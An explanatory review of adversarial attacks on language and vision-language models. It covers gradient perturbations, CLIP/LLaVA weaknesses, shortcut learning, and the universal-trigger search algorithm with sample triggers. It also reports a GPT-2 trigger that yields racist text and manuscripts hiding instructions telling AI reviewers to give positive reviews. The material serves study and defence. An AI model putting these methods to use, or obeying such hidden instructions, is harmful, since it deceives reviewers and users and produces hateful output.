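# Adversarial attacks that exploit model behaviour people cannot read, and their misuse against multimodal systems

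## How a pattern people cannot read becomes a way to attack a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of it concerns adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen to make a model do something its makers or users did not intend. One example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it that a road-sign classifier labels as a speed limit sign. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of such attacks, dates early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to calculate adversarial inputs for neural networks. These cases were odd because the change that fooled the model often meant nothing to a person looking at it.

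A model receives text and images as numbers, and training makes it rely on whatever numerical patterns predict the right answer, whether or not a person would recognise them.

### Text and images as numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers adjusted during training so that tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings. The model does all its later computation on these numbers. Gibberish also splits into tokens that have embeddings, so it affects the computation even though people can't read it.

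An attacker who alters text has to swap whole tokens, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". NIST lists this, together with the need to preserve meaning, as the main difficulty in attacking language models.

Images have no such gaps. A digital image usually stores each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, roughly the size that *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) gives for standard classification work, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. Many current models handle that list much as they handle text. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into square patches and fed them to the model as a sequence, like words in a sentence. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the sequence is 196 patches long.

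A perturbation is a change that an attacker adds to an input. For images, researchers usually set a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much any one pixel value may change. If ε is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the two usual aims within such a limit. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from the correct one. In a targeted attack, which is normally harder, the attacker looks for the perturbation that brings the output closest to an output they chose in advance.

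### What an attacker does with a gradient

During training, developers measure a model's error with a loss function J(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the input, such as a picture, and y is the right answer. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which lists how fast the error changes as each parameter increases slightly, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to x, and adjust the picture to increase the error.

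Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line. Their perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

which means: look only at whether each slope is positive or negative, and move each pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the error.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why such small steps matter starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m, changing each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For the 150,528 numbers above, if every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would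 typically move it by about 0.03, because its changes mostly cancel out. So a model can be barely affected by noise and still be fooled by a perturbation no larger than that noise. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that developers build them to behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train, and the one-line formula did fool a wide range of networks.

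In one of their demonstrations, a simple linear classifier told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by ε, set to a quarter of the brightness range, raised the error rate to 99%. The signs of the classifier's weights determine the pattern of shifts, and a person who views that pattern as an image sees nothing related to 3s or 7s.

All of this requires the gradient, which an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the parameters, as with a model that anyone can download, and black-box if the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers, as with a commercial chatbot. NIST also uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. Trial and error can work well for a black-box attacker against ordinary classifiers, and according to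 NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The other black-box route is to make the adversarial input on a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. For example, an attacker might perturb a photograph using the gradients of a downloaded model, then upload it to a commercial one. Transfer is usually only partly successful. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits using one network and tested them on another, the second network misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% for digits made with that kind of network's own gradients. The two networks were closely related and trained for the same task, although the training of one had included adversarial inputs.

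### How CLIP and a vision-language model fit together

Several of the best-known cases involve CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce embeddings of the same length. The text encoder uses a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

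The team trained the two encoders on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and compared every image with every text, about a billion combinations. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered it for all other combinations. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is largest when they point the same way. After training, a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog" in a shared embedding space. To classify an image, one embeds a short description of each candidate class and picks the description nearest the image.

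That procedure requires only that the right pairs score higher than the wrong ones on the data at hand, not that a person would see a resemblance between them. An attacker with access to the encoders can therefore compute the embedding of a target text and use gradients to perturb an unrelated photograph until its embedding is close to the text's. Jain and colleagues count attacks on this shared space among the main weaknesses of multimodal systems.

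A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a set of features Z. A trained matrix W converts these into "visual tokens", H = W·Z, each with the same number of entries as a word embedding. The language model receives the visual tokens and the user's words in one sequence. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 captioned images, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They left the image encoder unchanged throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this arrangement of encoder, connector (here W) and language model as the minimal template. Other models use more elaborate connectors.

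The visual tokens need not coincide with the embedding of any word, so an attacker can use an image to make small, continuous changes to a language model's input, which text does not allow. Because OpenAI published CLIP's parameters, an attacker also has white-box access to the image encoder of any model that uses CLIP's unchanged, even if the rest of the model is secret. Jain and colleagues argue more generally that multimodal models inherit the weaknesses of the encoders they start from.

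### Shortcuts

Small changes to an input can add up to a large effect on a model's output, but this does not explain why the model gives weight to such patterns. The usual explanation is shortcut learning. A shortcut is a regularity that a model relies on because it predicted the right answer in training, even though people meant the model to use something else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard version of the idea and illustrated it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions. It had learned to use location, and nothing in the training data showed that shape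 was the intended cue.

They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on an ordinary test but fails on data that differ systematically. An ordinary test comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same regularity, so a high score on it cannot rule out a shortcut. For example, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

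Larger datasets and stronger models have not solved the problem. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave current models the questions and answer options from three video-understanding tests but withheld the videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 58% to 63% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 51% to 61%, compared with 10% to 25% for guessing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% on one multiple-choice task about volume with no images at all, though scores on other tasks in the study fell by up to 60 percentage points without them. A model that answers "a rope" without seeing the video when asked what supports a person descending a cliff is using knowledge sensibly, and the fault lies mostly with the test. Still, given these results, a correct answer about a picture or a video is weak evidence that the model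 used it.

Geirhos and colleagues extend the account to adversarial inputs. The regularities in image data include fine, high-frequency patterns that people can barely see, and nothing makes a model favour the more visible ones. On this view, an adversarial perturbation changes patterns that do predict the label, though they claim only that shortcut learning explains such inputs "at least partly".

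### Nameable shortcuts, unreadable patterns and hidden instructions

Discussions of these attacks often run together phenomena that have different causes and call for different remedies.

Some shortcuts are easy to name once somebody has pointed them out, because they depend on particular words that a person can count and at least try to balance out. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and they tended to use words like "nobody" and "no" in contradictions. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 67% of the time on one large dataset, against 34% for always giving the most common answer. Niven and Kao (2019), in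 *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found similar cues in a reasoning test on which BERT, a language model from Google, had scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Picking whichever option contained "not" was right 61% of the time in the cases where that rule applied. Niven and Kao then added a reversed copy of each item, so that every such cue appeared equally often with both answers, and BERT's best score dropped to 53%, where chance is 50%.

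A pattern is unreadable when a person cannot tell from the input what it will do to the model. Examples include the perturbation that makes a classifier mistake 3s for 7s, and some of the nonsense strings that researchers find by using gradients to rank possible token swaps. An unreadable pattern can still be visible, like a string of gibberish in the middle of a message.

Hidden prompts are the reverse case, because people can read the instruction once they find it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes 18 academic manuscripts that concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review, using methods like white text on a white page. The machine-learning conference ICML also hid instructions in submitted papers, which would subtly mark any review written by a language model, as its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*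 (2026) explains. The conference rejected just under 500 papers for breaking its rules on AI use, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Anyone who selects the white text can read it and understand its purpose. Neither use depends on a pattern people cannot read, because the model is following an instruction in ordinary language, as its makers trained it to do.

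The distinction between unreadable patterns and concealed instructions can blur in practice. An attacker may perturb an image so that a vision-language model behaves as if it had received a written order, even though people cannot read the pattern. The remedy still depends on the input, so revealing concealed text would not help against such an image.

### From a pattern to an attack

That a model reacts to an unreadable pattern is a curiosity until someone can use it. For an attack on another party's system, a chain of conditions has to hold:

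1. The model relies on the pattern.
2. An attacker can find the pattern.
3. It works on many inputs.
4. It works on models whose parameters the attacker cannot inspect.
5. The people who use or run the system do not notice it.

An attack that meets the third condition is called universal. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on most images it is added to. Its counterpart in text is a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. Not every attacker needs to meet all the conditions. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards from their own keyboard has no bystander to deceive, and an attack on a product built on an open model doesn't need to transfer between models.

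In the handwritten digit example, some of the conditions held better than others. The classifier relied on the pattern, since the pattern was its own weights, and anyone with the parameters could extract it. The pattern was close to universal, because the same perturbation serves for every 3 and its negative for every 7. Transfer between the related digit networks was partial. A shift of a quarter of the brightness range leaves a visible grey mottling, though people would still read the digit correctly.

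## Trigger words that change a language model's answer on any input

Working out a new adversarial input for every message takes time, skill and usually a copy of the model. A trigger saves an attacker most of that work, because the same few tokens go in front of any text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find triggers with gradients, and tested them on models that judged film reviews, compared pairs of sentences, answered questions about a paragraph and continued a piece of text. Some of the triggers are ordinary English words whose effect is easy to explain afterwards, but another is a string of fragments that researchers still can't fully explain.

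### Changing one letter at a time

The search builds on *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an earlier method for altering single texts. *HotFlip* attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. A story of 200 letters, with 70 possible symbols at each place, allows 13,800 different one-letter changes. *HotFlip* estimated which change would be most damaging by running the classifier once and computing one gradient, rather than running the classifier on every altered story. The gradient contains a number for every symbol at every place, estimating how putting that symbol there would affect the loss. Subtracting the old letter's number from the new letter's gives an estimate of the swap's effect.

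On average, changing about 4% of a story's characters was enough to make the classifier pick a wrong topic. The changes hardly affected crowd workers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

Whole words were harder to replace because a swap can change the meaning of a text. If "good" becomes "bad" in a review, a model should change its answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original words and adding new ones at the front or the end. They also wanted a single addition that would work on every text.

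### How the search works

Written out, the aim is to find the trigger t_adv that minimises

E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ].

Here t is a text drawn from a collection T, the semicolon joins the trigger to the text, f is the model, and ỹ is the answer the attacker wants. The loss L is small when the model gives that answer with confidence. E is the average over all the texts. Averaging makes the trigger universal, because a sequence that works on one review but fails on the rest has a high average loss.

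The search needs white-box access to some model. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a length and fill it with a dull word, such as "the the the".
2. Put this in front of a batch of texts, for example positive film reviews, and compute the loss for the wanted answer, "negative".
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token, averaged over the batch.
4. For each position in the trigger, estimate how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there, and shortlist the most promising ones (20 to 100, depending on the task).
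5. Run the model with the shortlisted tokens and keep whichever give the lowest actual loss.
6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

The estimate in the fourth step is (e′ − e)ᵀ ∇L, where e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of the candidate, and ∇L is the averaged gradient. It multiplies the change in each dimension by the slope in that dimension and adds up the results.

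An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows one replacement. Say that "the" has the embedding (0.2, 0.1), the average loss is 2.4, and the averaged gradient is (1.5, −2.0), so the loss falls when the first number goes down or the second goes up. There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Step from "the" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.4, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.9 − 0.4 = −1.3 |
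| B | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.45 − 1.6 = −1.15 |
| C | (0.1, −0.5) | (−0.1, −0.6) | −0.15 + 1.2 = +1.05 |

The search shortlists A and B and drops C. But the gradient gives the slope only at "the", and the slope may be different at A and B, which are some distance away. Running the model might give a true loss of 1.9 with A and 1.3 with B. The search would then keep B, although A had the better estimate.

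Scoring an entire vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once, so the shortlist is worth making. The tokens in a trigger affect one another, so the best first token may depend on the second. Beam search therefore keeps several partial triggers at each step instead of only the best one. This made little difference for classifiers but helped substantially for question answering, where Wallace and colleagues kept five at a time. Restarting the search gave different triggers with similar losses, so a model has many effective triggers.

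### What the triggers did

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would prove little. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, it fell from 46% with one added word to 13% with ten.

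The triggers Wallace and colleagues found are nonsensical partly because they banned opinion words from the search. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the search on the same reviews with opinion words allowed and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Writing "bad bad bad", with no search, lowered it to 38%. A person might also hesitate over a glowing review that begins with three negative words, so these results are weaker evidence of a fault in the model than those obtained with the ban.

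Their classifiers were small by later standards, but the search also worked on a model with more general language training. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, tried it on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. A five-token trigger reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

A single added word could make sentence-comparison models fail. Wallace and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a dataset in which Gururangan and colleagues had found giveaway words. SNLI labels each pair of sentences as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions, and its accuracy on them fell from 89.46% to 0.15%. The words "sad", "scared" and "championship" lowered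 accuracy about as much by making the model label the same examples as neutral.

Adding a negative word such as "nobody" can reverse what a sentence means, so the model may have been right to change its answer. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) ran the search on a classifier that decides whether evidence supports a claim, and found that 8 of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither". Strong triggers were harder to find when the altered claim had to keep its meaning. But a reversed meaning can't explain "championship", which is not a negation and still reduced the SNLI model's accuracy to 0.06%.

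Wallace and colleagues also attacked question answering on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where a model answers by marking a stretch of the paragraph. They picked an answer in advance for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" and "january 2014" for "when", wrote it into the trigger, and used the search to choose the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model marked exactly the planted answer. Against BiDAF, the model they used to make the triggers, the attack succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions, 48.3% of "who", 44.0% of "when" and 46.7% of "where". The planted answer alone succeeded on 0.6%, 13.8%, 28.6% and 16.9%, respectively. The surrounding words therefore accounted for nearly all the successes on "why" questions, but a smaller share on "when".

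The last target was GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. Wallace and colleagues aimed for a kind of content, because no single continuation could suit every input. They wrote about thirty racist sentences and searched for six tokens that made those sentences more probable. The resulting trigger is a string of capitals and run-together word fragments that ends in a word for a racial group. They labelled 100 texts that the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote after this trigger, and judged 63 explicitly racist and only two harmless. (Their four categories for this sample add up to 110%, so at least one figure must be wrong.) With the group word alone as the prompt, 2% of the texts were explicitly racist. The trigger also worked on the 345-million-parameter version, where 58% of the texts were explicitly racist.

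These percentages come from texts that GPT-2 generated with the trigger as its only input. Wallace and colleagues show examples where a user's harmless sentence follows the trigger and the output is still racist, but they don't count how often that happens. The claim that the GPT-2 trigger works on any input therefore has much less evidence behind it than the same claim for "nobody".

In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams (2021) ran the search on GPT-2 for other subjects, making 50 triggers for each combination of a topic and a point of view. On average, vaccination triggers produced text about vaccination in 83% to 88% of samples, while flat-Earth triggers produced text about a flat Earth in only 6% to 19%. Controlling the text's point of view was much harder. Vaccination triggers tended to produce anti-vaccine text even when they had been made to produce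 pro-vaccine text. Heidenreich and Williams withheld the triggers for their more sensitive topics.

### Words that give away the label

Wallace and colleagues traced the SNLI triggers back to the way people had written the data. Their tool was pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

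Suppose a word appears in 1,000 second sentences and 900 of these are contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the data, so about 333 would be expected by chance. The ratio of actual to expected contradictions is 2.7, and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 0.99. A word unrelated to the label has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0.

Rare words distort the ranking. A word that appears three times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10 and would outrank the much more common word above. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, as did Wallace and colleagues. This lowers the common word's PMI only to 0.84, but the rare word's to 0.02.

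By this measure, "nobody" ranks above every other word in SNLI as a sign of contradiction. "Sleeping" and "cats", which also push models towards contradiction, are both at the 99.99th percentile. Gururangan and colleagues had traced such words to the crowd workers, who had to write a sentence contradicting a caption. Saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any activity, and many of the captions described dogs, so the workers wrote about cats. The measure doesn't pick out every trigger, though, since "adoptive", a trigger for the neutral label, is only at the 27th percentile.

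A correlation like this could be a coincidence, so Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. Instead of searching for triggers, they took words with very high PMI for contradiction and put them in front of entailment examples. The model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Anyone with the dataset could have found these triggers by counting words, without gradients or access to a model.

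As the same account predicts, triggers rarely turned a contradiction into an entailment. They lowered accuracy on contradictions by 8 to 19 percentage points on average, compared with about 89 for entailments. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models recognise entailment mainly by how many words the two sentences share. Gururangan and colleagues' results fit this, since 8.8% of entailed sentences consist entirely of words from the first sentence, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't copy words from the first sentence, because that sentence changes with each input.

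The shortcut also inflated ordinary test scores. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test examples by whether their classifier could label them correctly from the second sentence alone. ESIM, one of the two model designs that Wallace and colleagues used to make their triggers, scored 92.6% on the examples the classifier could label and 71.3% on the rest.

Newer data and models haven't got rid of these clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the second sentence. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found clues of the same kind in the sentences those models write.

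Word counts may also explain some of the film-review triggers. Arockiaraj and colleagues list "comedy" among the three most frequent words in positive training reviews, after excluding common words like "film", and "Blutarsky" is a character in the comedy *Animal House*. There is no obvious similar explanation for "zoning" or "tapping".

### Answers that fit the question word

Wallace and colleagues expected the SQuAD triggers to work in a similar way. They collected the four words on either side of every correct answer and computed how strongly each was associated with a type of question. Among the words before the answer, "because" was the most strongly associated with "why" questions, and it appears in the "why" trigger found by the search. But that trigger also contains "how", which never appears in the four words before the answer to a "why" question in the data.

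To test the associations alone, the researchers built 20 triggers for each type of question from words drawn at random from the ten most strongly associated ones, and kept the best. These triggers succeeded on 25.5% of "who" questions and 19.9% of "where" questions, well below the searched triggers and not far above the bare answer. They never succeeded on "why" questions.

A better explanation is that the models matched the type of answer to the question word. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) describes an experiment that tested how much models could answer from only the first few words of each question. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to "who?", "when?", "where?" or "why?" and added the trigger to the paragraph. BiDAF then chose the planted answer every time for the first three and 96.0% of the time for "why?".

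BiDAF's behaviour is revealing because it selected the planted date over every other date in every paragraph. Selecting that date is not in itself a mistake, since any date is a fair answer to the bare question "when?". The triggers also kept working when Wallace and colleagues replaced the planted answer and left the other words alone. Using a different violent phrase in the "why" trigger raised its success rate from 31.6% to 44.5%, and replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the "where" trigger gave a success rate of 49.2%. The surrounding words seem to mark where an answer of the right type can be found, whatever the answer is.

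Type matching leaves much unexplained. On full questions the attacks failed more often than they succeeded, so the rest of the question must also affect the answer. Word order mattered too. Shuffling the words around the planted answer cut the success rate of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7% on average, but that of a "where" trigger only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

### The GPT-2 trigger

Wallace and colleagues called the GPT-2 trigger nonsensical and did not explain why it worked. Subhash and colleagues studied it four years later and found that its last word, which names a racial group, does almost nothing on its own to make GPT-2 write racist text. When they removed the other fragments one by one from the left, racist output became less frequent at each step. They then tried the four words in all 24 possible orders. Only six orders produced coherent racist text, and five of those had the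 group word last. Replacing that word with the name of another group or a nationality also worked, but only five of 100 random English words in that position led to objectionable text.

Based on this, they proposed a geometric explanation. The trigger may land in the region where the model represents racist sentences, so the model continues as it would after a racist sentence. They averaged GPT-2's internal representations for the trigger and for several sets of sentences, then reduced the averages to fewer dimensions. The trigger was close to racist sentences and further from friendly sentences about the same groups of people.

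The evidence for this is weak. Compressing the numbers can distort distances, as Subhash and colleagues acknowledge. ChatGPT wrote the friendly sentences, so they may differ from the racist ones in style as well as in attitude. A trigger for anti-vaccine text also lay close to sentences in favour of vaccination, which suggests that nearness reflects topic more than opinion. Even if a trigger does lie among racist sentences, it is unclear why its particular fragments place it there.

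Unlike the GPT-2 trigger, "nobody" is a shortcut that people can name, so they can predict what it will do to a new example and pick other words that will do the same. The last word of the GPT-2 trigger reveals the topic but has almost no effect alone, and a person reading the fragments before it could not tell that they would turn harmless output into racist output most of the time.

### Who could use a trigger

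Wallace and colleagues argued that universal attacks are more dangerous than ordinary ones because, once a skilled person finds a trigger, anyone can copy it and use it without gradients or access to the target model. If triggers also transfer between models, even the person who finds one can work on a surrogate model trained on similar data. They describe modest but realistic uses, such as adding a sentence to a fake news story so that a filter accepts it, or editing a web page so that a home assistant reads out a vulgar answer.

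A universal trigger can, by definition, be copied and reused on any input. Attackers without access to the target model also need a trigger found on another model to transfer to it, and Wallace and colleagues' own measurements of transfer are mixed.

On SNLI, triggers made on two models transferred to a third, which used ELMo, a set of word embeddings that vary with context. The third model's accuracy on entailment examples fell by 90 percentage points on average, slightly more than for the two models attacked directly. This is to be expected, because all three models learned from SNLI and the giveaway words are in that dataset.

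The results were much weaker on SQuAD. The table shows how often triggers made on BiDAF succeeded against three models not used in the search, with the rate for the planted answer alone in brackets.

| Question | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 14.2% (3.2%) | 49.7% (12.9%) | 20.6% (0.0%) |
| Who | 21.9% (14.5%) | 4.2% (1.0%) | 15.4% (10.4%) |
| When | 20.8% (19.2%) | 31.4% (26.5%) | 18.0% (7.7%) |
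| Where | 9.4% (5.4%) | 5.9% (0.6%) | 9.4% (0.2%) |

The triggers' average success rate over the four question types is between 16% and 23% on the other models, compared with 43% on BiDAF itself. Part of the success on the other models does not come from the search. Against QANet, the "when" trigger did barely better than the date alone. Making triggers on two copies of BiDAF at once, each trained from a different random starting point, improved seven of the nine results for "who", "when" and "where". However, against the ELMo model, the new "when" trigger succeeded on 24.8% of questions, a lower rate than the date alone achieved.

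The paper's best-known SQuAD result, that 72% of "why" questions received the planted answer, comes from a shortened trigger used on the ELMo model. Wallace and colleagues removed words from the BiDAF trigger one at a time and queried the ELMo model to see which removals helped. This raised the success rate on "why" questions from 49.7% to 72.9%, so some of the deleted words had suited only BiDAF. An attacker could do the same with any model that answers queries, but the security argument was that attackers wouldn't need access to the target.

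An attacker who edits a web page may also have little control over where a trigger appears. When Wallace and colleagues moved their triggers from the start of the paragraph to the end, the "why" trigger became slightly more effective, but the effectiveness of a "who" trigger fell from 34.4% to 13.5%.

Wallace and colleagues point out that in all of these tests, models that shared a task had learned from the same dataset. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that a trigger transfers well when it exploits a regularity in training data the models share, and less well when it also depends on details of one model. The GPT-2 trigger fits this conclusion only loosely. Nobody has found the regularity behind it, yet it worked on two sizes of GPT-2. Subhash and colleagues report that it also made OPT-350M, a model from another company, produce racist text, but they give no success rate for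 that model.

A trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to notice. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) responded by generating triggers that resemble ordinary English phrases. These were harder to detect, both with automatic measures and for human readers.

Later work gave less reason to expect triggers to transfer between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested triggers on 13 open models. The triggers came from a descendant of the 2019 search and were aimed at chatbots' safeguards. They transferred inconsistently, and could fail to transfer even between two sizes of the same model.

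The original 2019 method has little effect on more recent models. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The 2019 triggers raised scores by 0.4 percentage points on average, while the team's own triggers lowered them by 40.2 points. To find their triggers, the team had a small language model propose short phrases and measured how much each phrase reduced the probability of the token that would normally begin the target model's answer. They chose the best phrase for each target before running any benchmark and added it unchanged to the end of every question. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because each method kept its own objective and the 2019 triggers were placed before the question. The new triggers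 also did less harm in that position, lowering scores by 25.1 points.

Wu and colleagues had to search for a trigger phrase separately for each model, using the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. The security argument therefore holds only in part, because someone still has to study the particular model under attack. But anyone can do that for an open model on their own computer, then share the phrase with people who have never seen the model's parameters.

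## Image classifiers that learn from patterns people cannot see

A model that compares sentences reacts to "nobody" because crowd workers used the word mostly in contradictions, a pattern anyone can find by counting words in the dataset. Photographs have no words to count, so it was long unclear whether the perturbations that fool image classifiers exploit a pattern in the images or a fault in the network. As with triggers, the difference affects whether an attack transfers to other networks, because a fault may be unique to one network.

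### How 3,072 small shifts add up

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A linear classifier could compute a weighted sum of these numbers, called the score, and answer "cat" if it is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.05 and a photograph of a cat scores +2.

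An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative weight by that amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.031, or about 0.0016, but all 3,072 together lower it by 4.8, to −2.8, and the answer becomes "dog". To get the same effect with fewer, larger changes, the attacker would have to switch about 96 values between fully dark and fully bright.

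Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to accidental steganography, which means unintentionally hiding a message inside something else. A linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger. They offered this explanation in place of earlier speculation that blamed overfitting (learning the accidents of the training examples) and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

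Linearity does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out that some perturbations succeed where a network does not behave linearly, and that less linear networks have not proved more robust. Their explanation, which fits the shortcut account, is that classifiers respond to patterns people cannot see because those patterns do predict what is in a photograph.

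### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

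E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done their worst to every image:

E[ inf_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and "inf" selects the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that a linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus the furthest an attacker can move it. If one feature has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can move it by 0.1, its usefulness under attack is 0.7. If another has a usefulness of 0.3 and an attacker can move it by 0.9, its usefulness falls to −0.6, so on average it points to the wrong class. Both features help on ordinary photographs, and ordinary training rewards a classifier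 for using both.

Goh also looked for useful but non-robust features in the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Individually, fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and none stood out as useful but non-robust. Adding many of the weak patterns together did produce such a feature, much as thousands of small shifts add up in the linear example.

### Training on images without non-robust features

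If non-robust features in the data make classifiers vulnerable, then removing those features from the training images should make an ordinary classifier harder to fool. Nobody has a list of these features, so Ilyas and colleagues could not remove them directly. Instead, they used a robust classifier as a filter. They had made it by adversarial training, which is training on perturbed images with the correct labels.

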